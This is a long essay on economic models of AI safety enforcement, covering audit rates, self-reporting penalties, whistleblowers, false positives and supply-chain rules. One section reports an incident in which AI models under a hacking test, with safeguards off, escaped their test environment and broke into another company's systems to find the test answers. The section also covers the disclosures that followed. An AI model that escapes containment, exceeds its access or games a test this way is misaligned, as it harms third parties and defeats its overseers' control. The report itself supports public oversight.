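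Raising the monthly chance of recognition from 5% to 15% triples the regulator's work and leaves the harm unchanged. The developer stops redesigning only when the chance passes 20%. Jin and colleagues find a similar threshold for investment in AI monitoring. More monitoring may only give the regulator more cases to process until it reaches the threshold, after which the firm stops persistently redesigning and causes harm only until the regulator recognizes the violation. A regulator that cancels a modest monitoring system because it sees no improvement may have been just short of the threshold.

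The threshold rises if the firm uses AI too. In the example, if AI cut the cost of a redesign from 20 million to 5 million, the regulator would need a monthly chance of about 29% instead of 20%. Frontier developers are likely to be better at using AI than the officials who oversee them, so this could be a serious problem.

Higher penalties for repeat violations would help deter redesigned violations. If the penalty for a second version were 90 million instead of 30 million, the developer would stop after the first even at a 10% chance of recognition. New York's law allows triple fines for later violations, though its caps are far below these sums. For the higher penalty to apply, courts would also have to treat a redesigned violation as a repeat of the old one.

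Enforcement is also limited by how many alerts people can review. Suppose an AI monitor scans 10,000 records, of which 20 show violations, and the staff can review 50 alerts. One monitor catches 90% of the violations but wrongly flags 1% of the clean records. It raises about 118 alerts. The staff can't tell which are real, so they review 50 at random and find about 8 violations. A less sensitive monitor catches only 70% of the violations but wrongly flags 0.2% of the clean records. It raises about 34 alerts, and the staff review them all and find 14 violations. Jin and colleagues conclude that when reviewers are scarce, the false positive rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks.

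*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* makes a similar argument about competition law, and distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising it as a violation. An AI auditor could easily notice that a developer had replaced one safety test with another, but it would take longer to work out that the new test is just as inadequate, and the developer would keep benefiting from the violation in the meantime.

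### Compliance that regulators can see

A developer that can satisfy the auditor with paperwork may not need to hide anything. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI developer that chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much harm to prevent. Its business customer requires a minimum standard of documentation, then decides how closely to monitor the system after buying it. The developer pays a penalty only if harm occurs and somebody has evidence.

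The developer provides exactly the minimum documentation. Anything more costs money and makes a penalty more likely. The amount of harm it prevents, e, depends on the strength of the evidence against it:

e = (F/k) × (H + Δ).

Here F is the size of the penalty, k is the cost of prevention, H is the exposure created by the documents and the customer's monitoring, and Δ is the exposure added by independent audits. If changing suppliers is expensive, the customer can do little about problems it finds, so it monitors less. This lowers H, so the developer prevents less harm, even though its documents look as good as before. Burnat and Davidson call this *proxy compliance*.

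In the example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm without prevention, and preventing all of the harm would be best for society. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the developer reduces the chance only to 37%. Lower switching costs bring it down to 27%. Independent audits can eliminate the harm whatever the switching costs, once Δ reaches about 0.42 (for comparison, H is 0.23 in the version with high switching costs).

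These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements, and the model has only one developer and one period. Burnat and Davidson also warn that audits can become proxy compliance if the auditor lacks independence or access. Mandatory incident reports add to the developer's exposure in the same way as audits. The amount they add depends on the penalty multiplied by the share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form, so if only half get through, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

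### Firms that learn where the limit is

Clear rules are easier to audit, but companies can also learn from them exactly how much they can get away with. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated this with markets of 80 firms over 240 periods. Each firm chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. The firms learned from their own profits and copied successful competitors.

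He compared five ways of regulating them, with 30 runs of each. Two had fixed rules, one vague and one precise enough for a computer to apply. The other three had rules as precise as the second's, but the regulator could change them. An adaptive regulator moved the limit and the audit rate when it saw more harm or more firms operating close to the limit. A learning regulator used an algorithm to decide when to tighten the rules, relax them or audit more. An anti-gaming regulator also adapted, but it randomised some of its audits and intervened when it saw signs of harm, even if a firm was within the limit. It had the same audit budget, so it could redirect audits but not add to them.

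| Regulation | Firms just within the limit | Firms over the limit | Harm to consumers (index) | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 | 4.6% |
| Precise, fixed | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 | 4.1% |
| Precise, adaptive | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 | 5.8% |
| Precise, learning | 38.2% | 18.5% | 0.183 | 8.8% |
| Precise, anti-gaming | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 | 9.8% |

With precise fixed rules, more firms moved close to the limit and harm rose. Adapting the rules reduced the harm a little, but about as many firms stayed close to the limit because they found the new one. The learning regulator did better, but it changed the rules more than ten times as much as either of the other two approaches, and real companies and courts would struggle to follow that much change.

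The anti-gaming design reduced harm the most among the precise rules. In a smaller set of runs, He removed its parts one at a time. Removing the interventions based on harm raised the harm index from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. With both removed and the audit probability raised from 12% to 16%, the index was 0.196. The choice of what to look for therefore affected harm more than the frequency of audits. A drawback of the design is that the regulator intervened more than twice as often as under the precise fixed rules.

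Even the best precise rules led to no less harm than the vague ones. This is weaker evidence against precise rules than it seems, because the model assumes that precise rules make firms adjust faster, copy each other more and exploit loopholes more harmfully. When precise rules only made the enforcement signal clearer, the harm index was 0.179, close to the figure for vague rules. The paper explicitly presents its results as describing a mechanism, not real firms.

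Some evidence suggests that real businesses learn in this way. *Slippery Fish* (2021) reports a randomised trial in Chile that audited vendors selling illegal fish and sent mystery shoppers to track them. Predictable or very frequent audits worked less well because the vendors learned to exploit loopholes. A campaign to inform consumers was almost as cost-effective as the audits. AI developers are very different from fish vendors, but a company with its own legal department would probably learn at least as quickly.

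### A smaller penalty for reporting

A regulator can avoid much of this contest by giving violators a reason to come forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that this can save money without weakening deterrence.

A developer that breaks a rule and says nothing expects to lose pF. If it can instead report the violation and pay a fixed penalty r, smaller than F, it will do so when r is less than pF, so the regulator sets r just below pF. A developer that violates and reports then nets G − r, almost exactly the G − pF it would expect from staying silent, so the option to report makes violations hardly more attractive.

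With a detection probability of 10% and a penalty of 600 million, hiding a violation costs the developer 60 million on average. If the penalty for a self-reported violation is 59 million, the developer will report it. If the violation is worth 50 million, the developer still complies, since hiding and reporting both cost more than that. If it is worth 80 million, the developer violates the rule with or without the reporting option, but with it the regulator finds out. The option lowers the expected penalty by 1 million, which the regulator can offset by raising the full penalty to 610 million and the penalty for reported violations to 60 million.

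A developer that reports its own violation always pays about a tenth of the full penalty. Silent violators pay roughly the same on average, since they pay the full penalty one time in ten. A full amnesty would be a mistake, because a developer could then break the rule, report it and keep the entire gain.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of self-reporting. The regulator doesn't need to detect violators who report themselves, and those violators face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one, which benefits them if they dislike risk. Suppose a regulator audits each of ten developers with a probability of 20% each year. If three developers violate the rule and report it, the regulator only has to audit the other seven, and the average number of audits falls from 2 a year to 1.4. It must keep auditing those seven at the same rate, or violators would expect a lower penalty from staying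 silent than from reporting. If every developer already complies, self-reporting brings neither benefit.

Developers who report a violation also have no need to hide it. In the earlier example with a fine of 640 million, a developer that stayed silent spent 30 million on hiding and expected to pay 40 million in fines, so it would rather report if the penalty for doing so were below 70 million. Society saves the 30 million, and the regulator learns about the problem while there may still be time to fix it.

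Self-reporting can make good use of audits but can't replace them, because it depends on developers believing that silence is risky. A developer that guesses a detection probability of 4% instead of 10% won't report at a price of 59 million. The regulator could lower the price, but then the rule would deter fewer violations.

Reports can also fail because they have other consequences. Let L be what the developer would lose in lawsuits or other proceedings once the violation became public. A reporter pays r + L for certain, whereas a silent developer pays F + L with probability p. Reporting is cheaper only if

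r < pF − (1 − p)L.

If the other liability, L, is 50 million, the reporting penalty has to fall from just under 60 million to under 15 million for the developer to report. Once L passes about 67 million, the developer stays silent even if there is no reporting penalty. A legislature could bar claimants from using the reports in court, but this would make it harder for victims to get compensation. The legislature could also raise the detection probability, which would make the developer more likely to face L even if it stays silent.

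Incident-reporting laws penalize developers for not reporting incidents, instead of offering a discount for reporting, and they cover events that may not involve any violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the main elements of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A developer still compares the cost of reporting with the cost of staying silent. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, so if an unreported incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, the expected fine is at most $100,000. A developer could easily expect reporting the incident to cost more than that in legal fees and lost business.

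### What employees can report

Employees can raise the detection probability without any audits by reporting violations. Suppose ten people know that a company skipped a test, and each has a 5% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 40%. If audits have a separate 10% chance of detecting the violation, the combined probability is 46%. The penalty needed to deter a gain of 50 million then falls from 500 million with audits alone to 108 million.

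The result depends heavily on whom the law protects. If only two of the ten are safe from retaliation and the others keep quiet, the combined probability falls to 19% and the necessary penalty rises to 266 million. SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

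Whistleblowers make violations harder to hide, because the company has to keep the secret among fewer people. They also make self-reporting more attractive, because the company would rather tell the regulator before they do. But whistleblowers can be wrong or have a grudge, so the regulator still has to investigate their claims. They are also unlikely to reveal harm that nobody at the company has noticed.

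### The Hugging Face incident

The largest test of AI incident reporting so far came in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected and stopped an intruder in its systems. On 16 July it published a security disclosure saying that an autonomous AI agent was responsible and that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

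OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI said its own security team had noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact.

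The authorities therefore learned of the break-in from the victim, and the public learned from OpenAI who was responsible. No audit uncovered the break-in. OpenAI's statement mentions Hugging Face, a software supplier, the owners of other affected services, outside advisers and the company's own safety committee, but no AI regulator.

California's law, SB 53, did not require a report. State officials said the incident fell below its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, blamed Governor Newsom's veto of an earlier, broader bill. The requirements in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

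The European position is less clear. The Commission's guidelines and the voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, both include cybersecurity breaches among the serious incidents that developers should report. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls these documents the most authoritative reading of the EU AI Act available without a court ruling, but neither is binding. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models in internal tests, and in July the Commission could not yet enforce the reporting duty.

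OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that developers will report incidents voluntarily. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and gone to the police, so investigators might well have traced it to OpenAI anyway. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the detection probability was high, and so was the expected penalty for staying silent. A week later OpenAI disclosed that its models had used four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. Outsiders might never have discovered those accounts, so this second disclosure is somewhat better evidence of candour, though the company was by then under intense scrutiny. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins within days, so publicity about one company's incident may encourage others to come forward.

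A company that discloses voluntarily also decides how much to tell. Three days after the announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published 23 pages and OpenAI had added seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI promised a technical report and brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, but the European Commission still had questions in November.

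In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its proposed definition of such incidents covers "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face break-in but apparently leave out a model that escaped its test environment without threatening anyone else's systems, an early warning that a regulator would want. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that California legislators are now also reconsidering the law's scope.

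## When stronger enforcement lowers joint welfare

If California's legislators widen SB 53, they will probably prevent some harm, but they will also give the state more to check. Audits take up skilled people's time, delay releases and sometimes keep a safe model off the market. If a regulator keeps adding audits, eventually the next one will do society more harm than it prevents.

The regulator should therefore raise the audit rate until one more audit would prevent only as much harm as it causes, counting staff expenses, delay and the risk of a wrongful sanction. In the example below, the regulator reaches that point well before it audits everyone and slightly before it deters everyone.

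### Finding the best audit rate

Suppose developers differ in how much they would gain by breaking a rule, with gains spread evenly from 0 to 100 million. Each violation does 150 million of harm, so society would be better off without any of them. The fine is 400 million. Audits always detect violations, so the detection probability, p, equals the audit rate. (All the figures are invented.)

An audit costs 80 million, including 5 million for staff time and 75 million for delaying a release. It also has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a model worth 2 billion to society, an expected loss of 200 million, which brings the full cost to 280 million. The risk of a wrongful block is the same whether or not the developer complies, so it doesn't affect the decision to comply.

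A developer breaks the rule if its gain is more than the expected penalty, 400p. The share of developers that do so is 1 − 4p, and their average gain is 50 + 200p, halfway between 400p and 100. Each violation costs society the harm minus that gain, or 100 − 200p. Adding the cost of the audits gives the expected loss per developer, in millions:

(1 − 4p)(100 − 200p) + 280p = 100 − 600p + 800p² + 280p.

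At an audit rate of 25%, the expected penalty reaches 100 million and nobody breaks the rule. Above that rate, the only loss is the cost of the audits, 280p, where p is the audit rate.

| Audit rate | Developers that break the rule | Loss from violations | Staff and delay | Wrongly blocked models | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 60% | 48 | 8 | 20 | 76 |
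| 20% | 20% | 12 | 16 | 40 | 68 |
| 25% | 0% | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 30% | 0% | 0 | 24 | 60 | 84 |
| 40% | 0% | 0 | 32 | 80 | 112 |

The total loss is lowest at an audit rate of 20%, when one developer in five still breaks the rule. Raising the audit rate by one percentage point costs 2.8 million per developer and adds 4 million to the expected penalty, which deters another 4% of developers. Each developer deterred therefore costs society 70 million. Deterring a developer that would gain 60 million from breaking the rule is worth this cost because it saves society 90 million, but deterring one that would gain 95 million saves only 55 million. The saving equals the cost for a developer that would gain 80 million, so the regulator should stop there, at an audit rate of 20%.

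Full deterrence costs only 2 million more than the best policy, but going much further does serious harm. Above an audit rate of about 36%, society is worse off than with no audits, and if the regulator audited everyone the loss would be 280 million. A regulator that judged itself by the number of violations wouldn't notice the harm, because that number is zero at every rate from 25% up.

### How harm and false findings change the answer

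The best audit rate depends on the harm, the fine and the accuracy of the audits. The table varies these one at a time, with amounts in millions.

| Change to the example | Full cost of an audit | Cost per developer deterred | Best audit rate | Loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 70 | 20% | 68 |
| Harm of 1,500 instead of 150 | 280 | 70 | 25% | 70 |
| Audits wrongly block 2% of models instead of 10% | 120 | 30 | 25% | 30 |
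| Audits wrongly block 26% of models | 600 | 150 | 0% | 100 |
| Fine of 600 instead of 400 | 280 | 47 | 16.7% | 47 |

Making the harm ten times larger raises the best audit rate only from 20% to 25%, because auditing at 25% already deters every developer. The larger harm has a much bigger effect on the loss from setting the wrong rate. With a harm of 1.5 billion, the loss is 70 million at 25%, about 73 million at 26% and 123 million at 24%. A regulator that isn't sure how much developers gain should therefore audit somewhat more than its best estimate suggests.

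Reducing false findings lowers the loss more than any change in the audit rate could. If audits wrongly block 2% of models instead of 10%, full deterrence becomes the best policy and the loss falls from 68 million to 30 million. If audits wrongly block more than 6% of models, the regulator should tolerate some violations, and at 26% it should stop auditing.

The regulator can reduce wrongful blocks by having a second team repeat the audit before it stops a release. If the second team costs as much as the first and makes its mistakes independently, only 1% of compliant developers lose their models. The full cost of an audit then falls from 280 million to 108 million, since the regulator needs the second team only for the 10% of compliant developers that the first one flags. At an audit rate of 25%, the loss is 27 million. A second audit matters most where compliance is high, because false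 findings can then outnumber correct ones.

A larger fine looks like an easy improvement in the last row of the table partly because the only wrongful sanction in the example is blocking a model, which does society the same harm whatever the fine. The example also leaves out concealment, which larger fines encourage.

### When everyone has the same reason to cheat

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives a more general model of the problem. Strategic classification is the study of how to score people who can change what the scorer sees, such as loan applicants who overstate their assets. This model lets a lender audit applications, whereas in most earlier models the lender could respond only by changing how it scored them.

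In the paper's running example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, who can qualify by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by faking an asset report, which costs 0.2. An applicant whose fake is detected loses 2 in total. If the lender checks 5% of asset reports, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. If it checks 40%, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. A developer choosing between running a safety test and forging the report faces a similar decision.

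Ebrahimi and Franceschetti then allow for false findings. Suppose half of the applicants are qualified, a loan is worth $10,000 and faking costs an unqualified applicant $2,000. Anyone the auditors flag loses $100,000, including the loan. The auditors catch every fake they examine, but they also flag 20% of the honest applicants they examine.

Without audits, every unqualified applicant fakes and gets a loan, so the lender makes the right decision half the time. Just below an audit rate of 8%, they all still fake, and the lender is right about 53% of the time. At 8%, faking is no longer worthwhile, so they all stop and accuracy jumps to 99.2%. Further audits catch nobody and only turn away honest applicants, so accuracy slips to 95% at an audit rate of 50%. Above that rate, honest applicants expect to lose more than the loan is worth, so they stop applying and accuracy falls back to 50%.

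The paper proves that the best audit rate in this kind of case is the lowest one that deters cheating, as long as deterrence gives higher welfare than having no audits. Under a similar condition, the result still holds when welfare includes the harm to people wrongly accused.

In the earlier example, the best audit rate was slightly below the rate that deters everyone because developers had different gains, and deterring the last few cost 70 million each but saved little more than 50 million each. In the loan model, every would-be cheat has the same gain, so they all begin to comply at the same audit rate. The same would happen in the earlier example if every developer gained exactly 50 million. The loss would climb from 100 million with no audits to 135 million just short of an audit rate of 12.5%, then drop to 35 million at 12.5%.

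Another result in the paper does favour tolerating some cheating. It applies when people gain the same amount from cheating but lose different amounts if an audit catches them, as a start-up and a giant company would. Suppose each violation is worth 50 million to the developer and costs society a net 100 million. Developers' losses when caught are spread evenly between 100 million and 600 million, and an audit costs 160 million. The best audit rate is then 25%, which deters every developer with at least 200 million to lose and leaves 20% undeterred. Deterring those as well would take an audit rate of 50%, which would cost another 40 million per developer and prevent a loss of only 20 million. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that some remaining violations don't mean the audits have failed.

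Their model also includes a benefit of auditing that the earlier example left out. A lender that can't audit has to ignore any information that is easy to fake, however useful it would be if true. In one extreme case in the paper, a lender without audits can do no better than reject everyone, whereas one with perfect audits can sort every applicant correctly. A regulator that couldn't audit would likewise have to disregard developers' own safety tests and treat careful and careless companies alike.

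### Who bears the cost of false accusations

Applicants respond to the expected penalty, so the lender can deter faking equally well by auditing 8% of applications with a $100,000 loss for each applicant it flags, or 16% with a $50,000 loss. The lender prefers the first option because it pays for half as many audits and wrongly turns away half as many good customers.

Honest applicants may prefer frequent audits with a smaller penalty to rare audits with a large one. With rare audits, 1.6% of them lose $100,000 each, and with frequent audits, 3.2% lose $50,000 each. The average loss is the same, but losing $100,000 may be more than twice as bad as losing $50,000 if the larger loss ruins somebody. If the harm grows with the square of the loss, the rare, large penalty does twice as much harm in total.

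Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that a lender that doesn't bear this harm always chooses the largest penalty the law allows and as few audits as possible. A social planner, meaning someone who counts everyone's losses, generally chooses a smaller penalty and more audits. When harm grows with the square of the loss, the planner's best penalty is

√(2(qα + c) / (κqα)),

where q is the share of applicants who are honest, α the rate at which audits wrongly flag them, c the cost of auditing and κ the weight given to the harm of a false accusation. With the settings the paper uses for its illustrations, this comes to about 4.8 times the value of the loan, with an audit rate of 18%. The lender would choose the maximum of 8 times the value of the loan and an audit rate of 11%.

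The penalty formula doesn't include the gain from cheating. If faking became more or less profitable, the planner would audit more or less often but keep the same penalty. This differs from Becker's advice to raise fines first, because Becker's basic argument doesn't include innocent people.

A regulator could easily end up in the lender's position. Its budget pays for audits, legislators judge it by the violations it prevents, and others bear the harm when it punishes a compliant developer. The right to a hearing and the European court's power to cancel a fine give it some reason to avoid such mistakes, since losing in court takes time and damages its reputation. The harm is also less personal than it is for a loan applicant. A frontier developer with billions in assets can survive a wrongful fine of 100 million, though a start-up might not.

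### Audits that drive out the wrong developers

Inaccurate audits can do harm beyond the money they waste. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) studies online advertising auctions in which the winning ad may harm people outside the auction. In principle, if audits make each winner expect to pay a penalty equal to the harm its ad does, the auction selects the ads that are worth most to society as a whole.

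Stronger enforcement can lower joint welfare when auditors can't reliably tell good ads from bad ones. In the paper's example, a beneficial advertiser values the slot at 1 and its ad benefits others by 1. A harmful advertiser values the slot at 2 and its ad harms others by 3. The auctioneer audits 10% of winners. An audited advertiser pays the penalty 50% of the time if it is harmful and 40% if it is beneficial.

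As the penalty rises, the beneficial advertiser drops out first, at a penalty of 25, because its expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.4 × 25 equals the value of the slot. The harmful advertiser stays until the penalty reaches 40. A penalty between 25 and 40 therefore removes only the advertiser that society wanted to keep, and no penalty can remove the harmful one alone.

This happens whenever the harmful participant's profit exceeds the beneficial one's by a larger factor than its chance of being penalised in an audit does. Here the harmful advertiser values the slot twice as much as the beneficial one but is only 1.25 times as likely to be penalised.

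Suppose a small company with a safe medical model expects a profit of 50 million, and a large company with a dangerous model expects 200 million. If audits of an outcome rule catch 30% of violators and wrongly flag 20% of compliant developers, the dangerous company is only 1.5 times as likely to be penalised as the safe one. Since it expects four times the profit, stronger enforcement would drive out the safe company first. If audits catch 80% and wrongly flag 5%, the dangerous company is 16 times as likely to be penalised, so it would leave first.

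The advertisers in the example can't make their ads less harmful, so they can only pay or leave. A developer can usually comply, which makes this outcome less likely. The danger is greatest when a safe developer can't prove it is safe because the rule is vague or the tests are poor. Parker and colleagues also warn that very large penalties may burden participants with small budgets the most. In their example, the penalty has to be 20 times what the slot is worth to the harmful advertiser.

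### Abandoned projects, exit and large firms

Developers also respond to audits before any take place. Suppose a company expects a safe model to earn 1 billion. As in the main example, an audit would cost it 75 million in delay, plus a 10% chance of losing the 1 billion, for an expected cost of 175 million. At an audit rate of 20%, the expected cost per project is 35 million, so the company won't start a project if it expects a profit of less than 35 million before audit costs.

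If the model would have been worth 2 billion to society and cost just under 1 billion to build, abandoning it loses society about 1 billion. If audits caused one developer in a hundred to abandon such a project, the loss per developer at an audit rate of 20% would rise from 68 million to 78 million. Nobody has counted real projects of this kind, and they would be hard to count because most leave no trace.

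There is better evidence that a company may withdraw more than a rule requires. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. Americans lost access too, though the order wasn't meant to affect them.

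Developers may also leave for places with weaker rules. A few weeks after Anthropic's withdrawal, the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and then published the weights. Anyone who had lost access to Anthropic's models could download that one, though it isn't known how many did. If a developer leaves and its model still reaches the people who would misuse it, the regulator loses its power to audit while the harm stays the same. (A state that refuses to join an agreement on AI safety creates the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

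The size of the market limits this risk. The European rules cover models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a developer can escape them only by giving up its European customers, not by moving its office. In the main example, complying costs a developer at most 100 million. Audits at a 25% rate add about 19 million in delay costs and a 2.5% chance of losing its sales. The developer therefore does better to stay in any market worth more than about 122 million to it. The EU and California are easily worth that much to a frontier developer, but a small country acting alone might not be.

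Policymakers may also want to loosen safety rules for fear that a rival power will dominate AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that loosening these rules would make a country more secure. He argues that racing without safety rules doesn't make countries more competitive and endangers them all.

The third worry is that regulation favours large firms. Willison (2024) quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, who argued that if the law makes the creators of general-purpose models liable for misuse, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" will be able to build them. Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. A $1 million audit costs a developer earning $500 million a year 0.2% of its revenue, and one earning $20 billion 0.005%. But 0.2% is still a small share, and California's heavier duties don't apply to developers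 with annual revenue below $500 million. Delay is probably a bigger burden, because a start-up with one product earns nothing while it waits to release it.

### Rules for only one company in the chain

Howard proposed regulating the uses of AI, particularly risky ones such as health care, and leaving the development of models alone. This would spare model developers the cost of audits. However, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that it could also make the finished products less safe.

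Their model has two companies. The first builds a general-purpose model and decides how much safety to put into it. The second is a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes, and can add more safety. In the simplest version, the finished product earns revenue equal to its total safety, t, which the companies share, here equally. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. If the first company adds s, the profits are

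t/2 − s² for the model developer, and t/2 − (t − s)² for the specialist.

A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the model, the finished product or both. Companies always meet the minimum or abandon the product. The table follows from these equations.

| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Safety added by the specialist | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
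| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Finished product at least 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Finished product at least 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Model at least 0.5, finished product at least 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Requiring a minimum safety level of 0.49 for the finished product can lower its safety from 0.50 to 0.49. Without the rule, the model developer has to invest in safety itself, because the specialist will add only 0.25 regardless. The rule forces the specialist to make up any shortfall before it can sell the product, so the developer stops investing and the specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit. With revenue shared equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and the worst of them reduces safety by a quarter.

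Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires like this in a broad class of cases where companies also invest in performance. The main condition is that both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. Only weak minimums, those at or below the level of safety the market would have reached anyway, can backfire, and a rule that applies only to the model developer never backfires.

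A strict rule for the finished product raises safety to 1, but the developer does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. Rules for both companies produce the same safety, and each company earns a third more than it would without regulation. Both would have liked to make this bargain privately, but the developer knows that once it has invested, the specialist can save money by breaking its promise. The law makes the promise credible, so companies may sincerely ask for regulation that binds their partners as well as themselves.

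In this version of the model, too, a safety rule can be too strict. If the minimum safety level for the finished product is higher than 2, four times the unregulated level, the companies can't both make a profit, so they abandon the product and people go without it.

The model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law, as Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East. It also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. A hospital software firm can't easily remove a general-purpose AI model's knowledge of biological weapons, and Laufer and colleagues note that adapting an AI model can make it less safe. Because specialists can't replace the developer's safety work as easily as the model assumes, a rule for specialists alone could do more damage than the table shows.

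Most frontier safety laws already apply to the model developer, so they avoid this problem. A regulator could still recreate it through its choice of audits. Suppose the law sets standards for both the developer and the specialists, but the regulator audits only the specialists because their products are easier to test. The developer can then ignore its own standard with little risk, and the result resembles a law that covers only specialists.

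Weak rules may also prepare the public for stronger ones, or they may leave people feeling that the government has already done enough. Dickens (2026) considers both possibilities in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* and finds the evidence unclear.

### When the harm could be catastrophic

In the main example, even a very large harm didn't justify an audit rate above 25%, because at that rate nobody wanted to break the rule. But some companies break rules by accident, and the threat of a fine can't stop them. Suppose 3% of developers do so, and an audit finds the mistake in time to prevent the harm. Each audit beyond the 25% rate then prevents 3% of H on average, which is more than the audit's full cost of 280 million if H is more than about 9.3 billion.

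The best audit rate now depends heavily on how dangerous a violation is. If a violation adds a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, H is $10 billion and the regulator should audit every developer. If it adds a 0.1% chance, H is $1 billion and the best rate is 25%. If it adds a one-in-a-million chance, H is only $1 million. Almost every developer would gain more than that by breaking the rule, so society would be better off without the rule or the audits.

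People who expect a catastrophe may also dispute the cost of auditing. Dickens argues that technological progress is normally good, but that progress towards something that kills everyone is an exception. Someone who takes that view of frontier AI wouldn't count a delayed release or a blocked model as a loss. The cost of an audit in the example would then fall from 280 million to the 5 million of staff time, and auditing every developer would be worthwhile for any harm above about 170 million.

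Laufer and colleagues note that some people think most concerns about AI are overblown compared with its economic benefits. Those people may think the example undervalues a blocked model. If the model were worth 20 billion instead of 2 billion, perhaps because it would speed up the search for new medicines, the full cost of an audit would be about 2.1 billion. Full deterrence would then be worthwhile only if a violation did at least 620 million of harm, and auditing everyone would be worthwhile only if it did at least about 69 billion.

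Neither side can settle the disagreement with data, since no AI catastrophe has happened and safety tests are far too small to measure rare disasters. But because the expected loss rises in proportion to H, a regulator can use its average estimate of H without deciding which side is right. If it gives a 10% chance to H being 10 billion and a 90% chance to H being 1 million, the average is about 1 billion, and the best audit rate is 25%.

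With the original costs, an audit rate of 25% is best for any harm from about 170 million to 9.3 billion, so two people whose estimates of the harm differ by a factor of fifty could still agree on how often to audit.

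## Enforcement between states

A government can avoid an international agreement by not signing it or by leaving later, whereas a developer can avoid Europe's AI rules only by giving up its European customers. Even if a government joins, no court can collect a fine from it, and inspectors see only the places it lets them enter.

The penalty for a violation is whatever the other governments can do on their own. They can stop selling AI chips to the violator, close their markets to its companies or freeze its assets. They can also abandon the limits they accepted in return, so the violator no longer benefits from their restraint.

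The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed mostly to talk. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so inspectors could not yet verify compliance.

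### How large a penalty can be

Suppose joining an agreement is worth M to a country, after subtracting the cost of following the rules. A member that cheats gains G and suffers a penalty F with probability p. An honest member may suffer the same penalty by mistake, with probability p₀. If staying out is worth nothing, the country's three options pay

M − p₀F for joining and complying,

M + G − pF for joining and cheating, and

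0 for staying out.

Complying beats cheating if (p − p₀)F is at least G, which is the deterrence condition with an allowance for mistakes. Complying beats staying out if p₀F is no more than M. The penalty therefore has to satisfy

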